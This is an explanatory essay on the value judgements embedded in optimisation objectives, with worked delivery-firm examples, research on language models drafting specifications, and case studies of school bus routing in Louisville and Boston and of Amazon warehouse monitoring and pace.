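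There is little evidence on how the template works in practice. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Project Flow, and they set up a public repository for others to contribute to. They are affiliated with universities and the AI company Hugging Face, so people outside Meta wrote the BlenderBot report. The samples suggest that the template can fit very different systems, but they don't test whether keeping such reports leads an operator to choose differently. Some operators will have to keep records anyway, since the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.

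### Specifications drafted by language models

When a language model turns the dispatcher's request for "low costs and happy customers" into code, it may supply a value for w that nobody at the firm picked.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fill such gaps without asking. The researchers took 100 complete optimisation problems and hid 178 facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions, but left the business setting and the figures visible. The model under test could question a simulated user, who answered only what it asked, before declaring that it was ready to write the formula. The researchers counted a silent assumption whenever a model treated a hidden requirement as settled without checking it, for instance by stating that every courier returns to the depot.

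Four models made between 0.42 and 0.71 silent assumptions per run. The best, Opus 4.8, recovered all the important missing facts in 58% of runs. Some of these gaps were purely factual, like the couriers' return trip, while others involved priorities, such as whether the company pays a penalty for unfilled orders.

Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, instead removed numbers from the problem descriptions. In one example, a food factory's description omits the penalty for delivering one of its two products late. Their system has a model write the code, then labels each number in it as known, if it appears in the description, or guessed. With the guesses unchanged, the code reached the correct score on 6% to 34% of problems, depending on the dataset. When the system asked a simulated user about the guesses, averaging 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem, this rose to between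 27% and 88%. The second set-up also let the model revise its remaining guesses, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement.

The simulated user always knew the exact answer, but a weight may not have a correct value to know. A manager can look up an hourly wage, but may name the first number that comes to mind when asked what a late minute is worth. The software will treat both numbers the same way. Somebody with the authority to decide the weight needs to answer the question, and their answer should go into the inventory with a reason.

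Models can also depart from a request that was complete. *OptArgus* catalogues 83 kinds of error, several of which change whose interests count:

- Substituting an objective: the request is to shorten the longest route, and the model minimises total distance.
- Softening a limit: a chemical tank must never fall below its safety level, and the model merely charges a penalty when it does.
- Hardening a preference: the request is to balance work between production lines as far as possible, and the model demands exactly equal loads.
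- Dropping a term: the model leaves out the cost of layoffs, so the plan fires and rehires people freely.

The catalogue also includes missing business rules that the writer of the request took for granted.

The OptArgus system looks for these errors by comparing the written problem, the mathematical formula and the program. A coordinating model sends each case to specialist models that check the objective, the variables, the constraints or the code, and the system merges their findings into a short ranked list. It raised no false alarm on 85% of 484 correct specifications, compared with 48% for a single model doing the whole job. When the researchers planted one error in each of 1,266 specifications, the system's first suggestion named the exact type of error 40% of the time. That accuracy can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it is too low to justify approving a specification on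 the system's findings alone.

Experts also marked 6,292 specifications that 13 models had written for the same 484 problems. Depending on the model, between 1% and 31% of the specifications that produced the correct score still contained a structural error, so an operator can't confirm that a specification is sound just by checking that its answer looks right.

Only 92 of the 6,292 had an error in the objective. This is limited reassurance, because the test measured departures from problems that already said what to optimise. The researchers also left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4, which would have made too few mistakes on these problems to be worth studying. But in the test by Ge and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made about two silent assumptions in every three runs. With a capable model, a reviewer should probably worry more about what the request left out than about whether the model misread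 it.

### Making the model list what it assumed

Ge and colleagues had models keep a running list of unsettled points under six headings. An operator can ask for the same list before accepting any code. For the dispatcher's request, it might begin like this:

| Heading | Point the request leaves open | What a model might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and trade-offs | The price of a late minute | 1 euro |
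| Decision scope | Whether the software may move a parcel to another day | It may not |
| Operational constraints | The longest permitted shift | No limit |
| Time boundaries | Whether to plan one day at a time or a whole week | One day |
| Relationships | Whether regular customers keep the same driver | They don't |
| Hard or soft rules | Whether a delivery slot is a limit or a preference | A preference |

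In the experiments, this method worked best when the model's questions were multiple-choice with room for a correction. The share of runs that recovered every important fact rose from 51% to 68%, and silent assumptions fell from 0.69 to 0.37 per run. This took about ten questions instead of two or three. In free conversation the gain was smaller, and the questions stopped too early in 41% of runs, so a person should decide when the list is complete.

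Next, the model should mark every number in its draft as stated, inferred or default, and quote the part of the request that supports each number it marks as stated. The model may miss some numbers, so a separate program should extract them all from the code for comparison, as the system built by Sadeghi and colleagues does. This comparison won't reveal a term the model left out, such as drivers' fatigue, because the code contains no number for it. To find missing terms, someone has to go through the affected groups one at a time and ask where each appears in the formula.

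### How an inventory goes wrong

People who write an inventory afterwards tend to explain the final version. When CarCorp's project failed, the data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another, a problem with the final target that had little to do with the original aim of better leads. A reviewer can look for older evidence in emails and the code's version history, and should mark any reason reconstructed from memory.

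To catch a filter missing from the list, the reviewer can count the records before and after filtering. If 60 drivers are on the roster and the optimiser receives 52, some rule has removed eight people, and that rule needs an entry in the list.

An inventory can also describe the code accurately and still be wrong about the running system. In their main experiments with SAILOR, for example, Sadeghi and colleagues ranked questions partly by how much each missing number affected the solution. They found no clear benefit and turned this feature off by default in the released version, so a description based on those experiments would not match what a new user runs. At the meat plant, a mismatch could arise whenever the manager selects a different set of weights.

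The remedy is to save the settings the optimiser loads for each run and recalculate at least one score by hand. According to the delivery firm's entry, Plan A should score 1,150. If the logged score is 1,090, either the weight in use is 0.3 or the software is counting only 180 of the 300 late minutes, and somebody has changed the specification without updating the inventory.

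## Converting weights and limits into exchange rates

Few customers or drivers could object to an inventory entry of "late minutes: 0.5", because it doesn't tell them what they stand to lose. A reviewer can restate it, mostly by dividing one weight by another, as a trade that anyone can have an opinion about: the delivery firm will let its customers wait up to 50 more minutes in total to save one paid driver hour. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) observes that technical details often hide the values in a decision system.

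### From weights to an exchange rate

A weighted sum multiplies each quantity f by its weight w and adds the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

If f₁ rises by one unit, f₂ has to fall by w₁/w₂ units to keep the score the same, and that ratio is the exchange rate. In the delivery firm's formula, a paid hour has a weight of 25 and a late minute a weight of w, so one paid hour counts the same as 25/w late minutes, which is 50 minutes when w is 0.5 and 25 when w is 1.

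Since only the proportions matter, *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) scales the weights so that they add up to one. This is convenient for proofs but easy to misread. At w = 0.5, the firm's weights become 98% for paid hours and 2% for lateness. If the firm records lateness in hours instead, a late hour has a weight of 30, and the shares become 45% and 55%. Both versions select the same plan every day. A manager who announces that service "counts for 55%" hasn't told anyone what the firm will pay to avoid a late delivery, so a reviewer should ask for the rate per minute. (In a recommender system, the scale also depends on how often users take each action.)

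Some modellers remove the units first. *A bi-objective optimization model to plan vaccination campaigns* (2023) warns that a weight mixes importance with a scaling factor, and that normalising the quantities avoids this only "somewhat". It converts each quantity to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. Across Plans A, B and C, wages range over 175 euros and lateness over 210 minutes, so equal weights value a late minute at 175/210, or 0.83 euros. If snow raises Plan A's lateness from 300 minutes to 720, the range triples to 630 minutes and equal weights value a late minute at 0.28 euros. The value placed on customers' time has fallen by two-thirds, though the operator has changed no setting.

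### Where one plan gives way to another

An exchange rate matters most where a plausible change to it would alter the decision. A reviewer can find where the decision changes by setting two plans' scores equal and solving for w. Moving from A to B costs 100 euros in wages and avoids 180 late minutes, so they tie at w = 100/180, or about 0.56 euros per late minute. Moving from B to C costs 75 euros and avoids 30 late minutes, so they tie at w = 75/30, or 2.50 euros per late minute.

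| Price of a late minute | Plan selected | What the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 euros | A | 180 more late minutes than B, to save 100 euros |
| 0.56 to 2.50 euros | B | 100 euros more than A, but not another 75 to avoid 30 more late minutes |
| Above 2.50 euros | C | 75 euros more than B, to avoid 30 late minutes |

Two managers who value a late minute at 0.60 and 2.40 euros have little to argue about, because they would run the same plan. The firm's current value of 0.5 euros, which came from last year's refunds, is much closer to a boundary. Valuing customers' time at just over 11% more than the refund would be enough to select B. The 100 euros that B costs also takes an hour off the longest shift, which the table doesn't show, so a driver could support B even if no customer cared about the lateness.

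An optimiser's chosen plan can jump in the same way even when there are thousands of possible plans. At the Czech meat plant, Vlk and colleagues found that a purchase weight of 10 left the value of leftover stock within 1% of its minimum, while a weight of 100 more than doubled it. Someone who tested only the smaller value would have concluded that the purchase weight hardly mattered.

### Changing what counts as late

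Redefining a feature can shift an exchange rate without any change to the weights. At w = 1, the firm runs Plan B. Suppose twenty customers wait 15 minutes each under Plan A, six wait 20 minutes each under B, and four wait 22.5 minutes each under C. If the firm starts counting lateness only after a ten-minute grace period, the totals fall from 300, 120 and 90 late minutes to 100, 60 and 50. The scores become 1,100, 1,160 and 1,225, and the firm goes back to Plan A. For B to win again, w would have to exceed 100/40, or 2.50.

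With the grace period, only 40 of the 180 minutes of waiting that B avoids still count. This affects the choice between A and B in the same way as cutting the price of an actual late minute from 1 euro to 0.22. The grace period needn't be a trick, since late customers wait longer on average under B, and a manager may honestly believe that the first ten minutes bother nobody. But a reviewer who compares the old and new weights will find no difference. It is safer to state the exchange rate in minutes that customers actually wait.

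### Two traffic-signal programs

*EvoSignal* (2026) gives an unusually complete record of what changing the weights can do. In its system, language models write and revise programs for controlling traffic lights, and a simulator scores each program on three measures. Travel time is the average duration of a trip, queue length is the number of queuing vehicles, and waiting time is the average time that currently stationary vehicles have been stopped. The researchers ran searches with two sets of weights on an hour of traffic at 12 intersections in Jinan, China, and took the best program from each.

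| | Default program | Program favouring travel time and queues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on travel time, queue and waiting | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 |
| Travel time | 277.74 s | 271.85 s |
| Queue length | 163.29 vehicles | 155.53 vehicles |
| Waiting time | 34.31 s | 41.98 s |

The researchers then scored both programs with each set of weights, using the same simulated traffic both times. Under the default weights, the second program gains 0.0051 points for its shorter trips and queues and loses 0.0148 for its longer waits, so it ranks lower. Under the other weights, it gains 0.0076 and loses 0.0020, so it ranks higher.

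With the default weights, one second of waiting is worth about 7.5 seconds of travel time at the default program's results, even though travel time has the larger weight (0.40 against 0.30). This rate comes from the slope of the score, in which each measure contributes its weight divided by (1 + measure/scale). The scale is 100 seconds for travel time and 50 for waiting. With the second set of weights, one second of waiting is worth about 0.8 seconds of travel time at the same results and 0.7 at the second program's results. Because the score is curved, the exchange rate changes with the results, so a reviewer has to state which results it applies to.

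The default program keeps raising the priority of a direction it hasn't served recently, and raises it faster when more vehicles are waiting there. The second program caps this bonus, a difference that drivers at a red light would notice. The researchers didn't test how much of the extra waiting comes from the cap.

The weights describe what the search rewarded in Jinan, so they also don't guarantee results elsewhere. On one set of Hangzhou traffic, the default program beat the second on all three measures, including the two that the second program's weights favoured.

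### What a limit costs

A limit also has a price, but the operator has to calculate it. At w = 1 the firm prefers Plan B, which scores 1,220. If it forbids shifts longer than eight hours, the only plan left is Plan C, which scores 1,265. The limit costs 45 euros a day, which is 75 euros more in wages minus 30 euros for the lateness it avoids. The firm therefore gives up 45 euros a day to cut the longest shift from ten hours to eight, a trade-off that both a driver and an accountant can dispute.

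That figure depends on w, the price of lateness. At w = 0.5, the firm would run Plan A if there were no limit, and the limit costs it 70 euros. When w is above 2.50, the limit costs nothing because the firm would choose Plan C even without it.

Economists and engineers use a related idea, the shadow price. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) defines it as the change in the best attainable score per tiny unit by which the operator relaxes a constraint. To see how it works, suppose the firm could vary the longest shift smoothly, and that the best score with a longest shift of s hours were 1,220 + 10(10 − s)². Left alone, the firm would choose ten hours. Under a nine-hour limit, the standard method is to write a Lagrangian, which adds the limit to the objective with a multiplier λ:

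L(s, λ) = 1,220 + 10(10 − s)² + λ(s − 9)

At the best plan, the slope of L with respect to s is zero, which gives λ = 20(10 − s). The firm will go up to the limit, so s is 9 and λ is 20. The limit costs the firm 10 euros in total, but loosening it slightly would save money at a rate of 20 euros per extra hour. Six extra minutes would save 1.90 euros. Close to the limit, λ therefore works as a weight on shift length, even though nobody entered it.

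*Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, gives the conditions under which the multiplier equals this rate of change. The best lower bound obtainable from the Lagrangian must equal the best score, a property called strong duality, and the best score must change smoothly as the limit moves. Strong duality usually holds for convex problems, in which any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted and scores no worse than the same blend of their scores. It is guaranteed for a convex problem if some plan meets every limit with room to spare. Where the best score has a kink, it changes at different rates when the limit is tightened and when it is loosened, so there is no single shadow price.

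The delivery firm's real choice doesn't meet these conditions, because it can't run 60% of Plan B and 40% of Plan C on the same day. At w = 1, a limit costs nothing until it drops below ten hours, when the cost jumps to 45 euros and stays there down to eight hours. Dividing 45 euros by two hours gives 22.50 euros per hour, but no small change to the limit has that price. The 45 euros is the cost of one particular change, so it is only the discrete counterpart of a shadow price.

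For the same reason, the solver company Gurobi doesn't supply shadow prices for models with whole-number decisions. Gurobi's *Why can't I get the Pi values for a MIP problem* points users to scenario analysis, which can be as simple as changing the limit, solving again and comparing the scores. It also describes a workaround, fixing the whole-number decisions and reading prices from the rest of the model, but warns that these prices reveal very little. If an operator quotes a shadow price for a routing system, the reviewer should ask how it was calculated.

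The meat plant's policy of slaughtering extra pigs to protect jobs and its reputation gives an example of a usable price. Vlk and colleagues solved the problem again with different quotas. Without a quota, the best number was 689.75 pigs (the model allowed fractions). With a quota of 1,000, purchase costs were about 12% higher, although the penalty for fast-spoiling leftovers roughly halved. From 900 pigs upwards, each extra hundred added 4.5% of the lowest possible purchase bill. Managers can compare that cost with the jobs the quota protects.

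### Plans that no weight selects

The Pareto front is the set of Pareto optimal plans, those that no other plan beats. Comparing plans along the front shows the available trade-offs before anyone picks a weight. Champion notes that people who can't state their priorities precisely may find "knee" solutions useful. These are points beyond which a small further gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. Plan B is a knee because moving from A to B costs 0.56 euros per late minute avoided, while moving from B to C costs 2.50.

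Trying many weights may not reveal the whole front. Suppose the firm finds a Plan D with 46 paid hours and 118 late minutes. No plan beats it on both counts, since A and B have more late minutes and C has more paid hours. D scores 1,150 + 118w. It beats B only if w is above 25, and it beats C only if w is below 25/28, or about 0.89. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the firm's optimiser will never select D.

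No weight selects D because a mixture of other plans does better. If the firm ran Plan B for fourteen days and Plan C for one, it would average 118 late minutes a day, the same as D, with a wage bill of 1,105 euros instead of 1,150. That is a fair argument against D for a firm that can average over days. But if a contract allows at most 119 late minutes on any single day, D is the cheapest plan that complies, so a constraint can select a plan that no weight can.

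Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, shows that a weighted sum can miss a balanced compromise. He constructed a front on which mixtures of the two ends beat everything between them, and tried 99 weights on it. The weighted sum selected only the ends, where one criterion is at its best and the other at its worst. It never selected the available compromise with both criteria at about 0.56, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

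Other formulas can reach such plans. One that Frommann tested multiplies a plan's shortfall from the best value on each measure by a weight, and scores the plan mainly on the largest result. The best values among the four delivery plans are 40 paid hours and 90 late minutes. With weights of 4.5 per paid hour and 1 per late minute, the largest weighted shortfalls are 210 for A, 30 for B, 31.5 for C and 28 for D, so D wins. Dividing one weight by the other doesn't give an exchange rate for this formula, because improving the measure with the smaller weighted shortfall has almost no effect on the score. The reviewer has to compare whole plans.

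Which plans are on the front also depends on which counts the operator lists. For example, plan B would beat another plan with 45 paid hours, 125 late minutes and a longest shift of seven hours on both scored counts, so software that discards beaten plans would remove that plan before anyone saw it. If the operator had listed shift length as a third count, the plan would have stayed, because its longest shift is shorter than any other plan's.

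### Goods that people refuse to price

Some people will object to pricing a driver's rest or safety at all. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* makes the related complaint that mathematical definitions of fairness are often very different from how people think about fairness in a particular context.

Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if no common scale measures both. One argument that such goods exist starts with a manager who has compared the rest drivers get under Plan C with Plan B's lower wage bill and can't say which plan is better. If the manager thought the plans exactly equal, taking one euro off C's wage bill would make C the better plan. But the manager still can't say which is better, so the manager doesn't think them equal, and no exact price for an hour's rest describes the manager's view. Naming a price also raises a practical worry, because a dispatcher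 who learns that the eight-hour limit costs 45 euros a day may start to treat long shifts as something the firm can buy.

The usual reply is that the firm has to run some plan, and any plan implies a trade-off whether or not somebody writes it down. By running B, the firm pays 100 euros to avoid 180 late minutes and declines to pay 75 more to avoid another 30. The manager's distaste for the calculation doesn't change how long customers wait. This is right about the consequences, and it is a good reason to work out the exchange rates of a system already in use. But we learn less from it about what anybody values. Running B is consistent with a manager who would pay anywhere between 0.56 and 2.50 euros to avoid a late minute, but also with one who tossed a coin or only wanted to get rid of the eleven-hour shift.

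The reply fails when somebody treats a right as a strict limit. Suppose the firm holds that no driver should work more than eight hours, whatever the saving. If keeping to this limit costs 45 euros today, the firm's choice shows only that the limit is worth at least 45 euros to it. The firm would also have paid 450 or 4,500 euros, because there is no maximum it would pay to keep the limit.

The distinction affects how the operator should write the specification. With a penalty of 500 euros for any shift over eight hours, the software chooses Plan C today, as it would under a strict limit. On a day when keeping to eight hours costs 600 euros, it will incur the penalty instead, and the driver will work late. A reviewer who finds a large penalty in the code should ask whether the operator meant a price or a prohibition. Some formulas fall between the two. Frommann describes "desirability" functions,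 which rate each criterion from 0 to 1 and multiply the ratings, so a plan rated zero on any criterion scores zero overall.

Strict limits still leave trade-offs. Someone has to choose eight hours over nine, and traffic can turn an eight-hour plan into a nine-hour day, so the firm must decide how much slack to pay for. Limits can also conflict. If the firm had also promised customers no more than 80 late minutes a day, none of its plans would keep both promises, and someone would have to decide which to break.

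## Delivery routes, school buses and warehouses

A route plan with too little slack can look workable until drivers try to follow it. In August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools, the district around Louisville, Kentucky, began the school year with new bus routes from the route-optimisation company AlphaRoute. Government Technology reported that some pupils got home as late as 10 p.m. on the first day. Drivers told Louisville Public Media (2023) that their routes were impossible, and the district cancelled classes for six days.

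### Stop times and linked runs in Jefferson County

The district was short of drivers. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times, so the district hired AlphaRoute to plan start times and routes together. After the failure, the district commissioned an audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, which reproduces the form AlphaRoute used to ask for objectives and limits. The question marks are the district's, and AlphaRoute later added its own figures beside some of the answers.

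| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | 60? seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per pupil | 10? seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20? minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes was the target, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

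When nobody has timed the stops, the value judgement is whether to guess high and risk paying for buses that aren't needed, or guess low and risk leaving children waiting at the kerb. On an invented run with 15 stops and 45 pupils, loading takes 22.5 minutes by the district's figures and just over 11 by AlphaRoute's. If the district's guess is right, a bus scheduled on AlphaRoute's figures will be about 34 minutes behind by the end of its third such run.

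AlphaRoute lowered the number of older pupils per bus, but Prismatic Services concluded that all of AlphaRoute's other changes made it easier to cut the number of buses and probably harder to complete the routes on time. The five-minute arrival also left children who relied on school breakfast no time to eat it in the cafeteria.

The objective changed on the same form. The district had asked for efficiency that would improve pupils' experience, through later starts for older children, less crowded buses and shorter rides, but AlphaRoute's note began with reducing the number of buses. The auditors complain that this ignored crowding and long rides. That is a little unfair, because both remained as limits, of 60 or 55 older pupils per bus and 70 or 90 minutes per ride. But shortening a 65-minute ride would not in itself improve a plan's score, because the ride is already within the limit.

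The auditors thought the most damaging setting was probably another limit, which let buses drop pupils up to 40 minutes before the first bell and collect them up to 40 minutes after the last. Some district staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use this only in exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable in its drafts. If a score counts buses but not waiting time, the optimiser will use all 40 minutes wherever that saves a bus, so a planner who wants an exception to stay rare has to add a penalty for it or cap how often it can occur.

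Some of the judgements were explicit. The district said in one of its answers that pupils at magnet schools, which draw children from across the county to special programmes, could have the least desirable start times because they had chosen to go there. Their permitted rides were also 20 minutes longer. The district let AlphaRoute assign children different buses in the morning and afternoon. AlphaRoute told the auditors, without giving evidence, that keeping children on the same bus both ways adds 10% to the number of buses. The auditors estimated that more than 80% of the routes on the first day differed between morning and afternoon.

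The school board approved the new start times in March 2023. Prismatic Services found that presentations to the board had described broad aims but hardly explained the trade-offs, so members voted without seeing how much of one aim the plan gave up for another. It also found that the planning of start times and routes had not included the district's transport department, so the staff most likely to know how long a stop takes had not supplied the numbers.

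The burden fell on pupils, their families and drivers, and was heaviest at the end of each chain of runs. Drivers had been used to two runs each morning and afternoon, or three if they also served an early childhood school. By January 2024, 358 of 554 buses were making three runs in the morning, and 324 of 564 were making four or five in the afternoon. The auditors asked principals when their last morning bus arrived. Among principals whose schools started by 8:10, 56% said it came by the opening bell. Among those whose schools started at 9:40 or later, none said so, and 39% said it came more than half an hour late.

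Delays passed from one run to the next would produce that pattern, but the survey can't isolate the effect of the stop times. The district also had about 50 fewer drivers than a year earlier and had introduced a new school-choice plan. Families were still applying over the summer, which left planners little time to adjust the routes. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that some of the audit's findings were untrue. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) reports that the company later sent the board a 16-page reply.

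The district's managers objected to how the auditor had presented the recommendations but agreed with nearly all of them, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). They also proposed ending buses for 14,000 pupils at magnet and other specialised schools. The board postponed its vote after receiving the audit, WDRB reported, and approved a version of the cut in April 2024. Magnet families already had the worst times and the longest rides, and many now lost their bus service.

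### Start times in Boston

Hanlon ran operations at Boston Public Schools in 2017, when that district tried to optimise its own start times. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model, which Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes*.

The difficulty is that no school has a transport cost of its own. A school that starts at 7:30 may be cheap to serve if its buses can go on to a neighbour at 8:30, and expensive if the neighbour also starts at 7:30. The researchers therefore gave the score one term for each school's start time and another for each pair of schools:

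score = Σ cₛ(tₛ) + Σ cₛᵤ(tₛ, tᵤ)

Here tₛ is the start time of school s, cₛ is the cost of that time for school s alone, and cₛᵤ is the cost that depends on the times of schools s and u together. Routing every bus for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the model estimated transport costs from simulated routes. The same formula could include other goals, with weights that the district could vary to compare timetables.

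Boston wanted more secondary pupils to start after 8 a.m. and fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4 p.m. It also wanted to give suitable times to pupils with particular medical or educational needs, and to save money on transport. The first goal rested on medical evidence that early starts deprive teenagers of sleep. In early December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved a policy reflecting these goals, and the district published the timetable a day later.

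The timetable did very well on the measures in the objective. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. But the district was reusing buses, so if teenagers started later, other pupils had to start earlier. Many elementary schools would have opened at about 7:15 or 7:30 and sent children home in the early afternoon. More than four-fifths of schools would have changed their times, some by about two hours.

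Families objected that small children would have to get up in the dark, that parents would need to find and pay for afternoon childcare, and that they had only months to rearrange their work. The district's announced goals covered what each school's new hours should be, but did little to limit how much those hours changed. The district withdrew the timetable before Christmas.

Unlike the children in Louisville, these families could see in advance how the specification would affect them, because the district had published each school's new time. Parents could understand what a 1:30 finish would mean for them without understanding a pairwise cost term. Boston did keep the researchers' routing software, which let it run 50 fewer buses and save about $5 million a year.

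The model's designers thought the argument had left out the old timetable. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, reported their view in a 2018 *Wired* essay, *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI*. The existing start times had built up over decades, and schools with whiter and better-off pupils had disproportionately received the more convenient ones. Nobody had presented the timetable as a choice, so few people had attacked it. On this view, the model exposed an old inequity, and some of the anger came from families who stood to lose an advantage.

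This is a good argument against treating the existing timetable as neutral. A reviewer who records the burdens of a new plan should record those of the old one in the same units. The argument is weaker as a defence of the new plan. A parent on a low wage who can't leave work at one o'clock has a reason to object to the new time however unfair the old timetable was, and the district could have reduced the old inequity in other ways, such as changing fewer schools each year or paying for more buses.

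### Idle scanners in Amazon's French warehouses

A school bus planner can ignore waiting because nobody measures it, but in its French warehouses Amazon measured employees' pauses by the minute. Each employee carries a scanner, and managers use the records to move people between tasks, put teams together and assess staff every week. The dispute in the warehouses was over how Amazon defined the features it measured. Delivery platforms build rider scores from similar records.

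France's data protection authority inspected two of the warehouses in November 2019 after reports in the press, and it also received complaints from employees. On 27 December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs them, 32 million euros. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the authority's summary of its decision, lists three indicators that it considered unlawful:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signals an error when an employee scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
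- "Idle time" signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signals an interruption of between one and ten minutes.

The regulator accepted that Amazon needed close control of its stock and had a legitimate interest in quality and safety. It objected that employees might have to justify any pause, and that Amazon kept every indicator for every worker for 31 days when weekly totals would have been enough for assessment and training.

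"Idle time" is a poor name for what the scanner records. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon gave three typical causes of long scanner inactivity: a technical fault, a worker who hasn't mastered the task, and an excessive unauthorised break. Of these, only the break is idleness. The threshold also determines how much of the day is labelled idle. If a scanner is inactive for 12, 25 and 35 minutes, a ten-minute threshold gives three incidents and 72 idle minutes, while a thirty-minute threshold gives one incident and 35 idle minutes.

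The same commentary describes a second rule, which can penalise workers for having a good week. Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining when a worker accumulated too much idle time, or when their performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. If someone who usually handles 300 items an hour manages 340 one week and then goes back to 300, their performance has fallen by nearly 12%, which is enough for a letter, even though a colleague who handled 300 in both weeks would not get one.

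Amazon called the regulator's conclusions factually incorrect. It said that the first indicator protected quality and safety, because employees need time to inspect each item and to adopt a good posture when reaching or twisting, and that the second helped teams find serious faults in the supply chain. But it promised to drop the first and to raise the idle threshold from ten minutes to thirty. A manager would presumably want to know about a jammed conveyor in less than thirty minutes, so the concession suggests that the ten-minute threshold had not been essential for finding faults.

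Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025. The court found all three indicators lawful, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of European court decisions. It upheld the finding that Amazon had no good reason to keep them all for 31 days, and cut the fine to 15 million euros. The 2023 decision can therefore no longer be cited as proof that such indicators are illegal in France.

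CNIL and the court partly disagreed about what the indicators measured. CNIL described the latency indicator as constant monitoring of even very short interruptions. According to PPC Land, the court held that this indicator covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks, so it was not excessively intrusive. The court also noted that the idle indicator appeared only after ten consecutive minutes and didn't affect legally required breaks, and that the 1.25-second rule didn't pressure anyone to work faster.

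The court was asked whether the indicators were lawful, but a lawful indicator can still be a bad measure. If a worker's scanner battery fails and the dashboard lists the lost time as idle, the ruling doesn't help that worker. The practical remedy is to record the cause along with the minutes, and to exclude time lost to technical faults from any total that managers use to assess people.

### Pace and injuries in Amazon's American warehouses

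In the United States, the argument over Amazon's warehouses has been about how fast people work. In December 2024, the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions published a report by its majority staff, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-Off"*. The committee's chair, Bernie Sanders, was a longstanding critic of Amazon, but the report's most important evidence came from Amazon's internal studies.

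One of these, Project Soteria, began in 2020. During the pandemic Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining people for working too slowly and had given them more time off. The project's team linked both policies to fewer injuries and asked the company to keep them, but senior managers declined. In 2021 the Project Elderwand team studied employees who pick items from shelves that robots bring to them. It proposed a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or one every 18.6 seconds. Amazon didn't adopt the limit. The committee's staff concluded that the company had repeatedly put speed ahead of safety, and said that its warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average.

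Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. It said one internal team had explored whether pace causes injuries, and another had reviewed that work and found its conclusions invalid. It also denied setting fixed quotas and pointed out that its injury rates had fallen since 2019.

The objection to Soteria is plausible. Amazon changed many things at once in 2020, including how many people it employed and how far apart they stood, so a fall in injuries that year could have had several causes. But a company that doubted the result could have tested it by slowing the pace at some warehouses and not at others. Elderwand's limit is easier to assess, because a reviewer can ask what the company would lose at 1,940 picks and how many back injuries it would expect to avoid.

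Those two figures would give an exchange rate between parcels and injuries. The workers who get injured had no part in setting it. Outsiders learned of the studies only because a Senate committee had asked for documents and interviewed employees. Later in December 2024, Amazon settled a group of federal cases on strain injuries and agreed to company-wide measures to reduce such injuries. Several states also have laws on warehouse quotas.

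### Measuring whether drivers share the work fairly

An operator that wants to treat workers better may add a fairness term to the objective. Routing researchers have done this for years, usually by penalising differences between drivers' workloads. Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2018) examined six ways to measure these differences in *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* and found that the choice between them has consequences many modellers had overlooked.

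Suppose the delivery firm has four drivers and three ways to divide a day's parcels among them.

| Plan | Shifts (hours) | Total hours | Longest shift | Gap between longest and shortest | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 8, 8, 8 | 28 | **8** | 4 | 1.5 |
| Q | 7, 7, 9.5, 9.5 | 33 | 9.5 | **2.5** | 1.25 |
| R | 7, 8.5, 8.5, 10 | 34 | 10 | 3 | **0.75** |

Each of the three measures selects a different plan, so a manager could truthfully describe any of the three as the fairest. The standard deviation and the Gini coefficient, two other common measures of inequality, both select R.

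Plan R wins even though, when each plan's shifts are ranked by length, every shift is longer than its counterpart in Plan P. The drivers work six more hours between them, and their only gain is that their shifts are more alike. Matl and colleagues call such results "workload inconsistent". In small routing problems, which they could solve exactly, they found these results often enough to warn modellers against dismissing them as curiosities.

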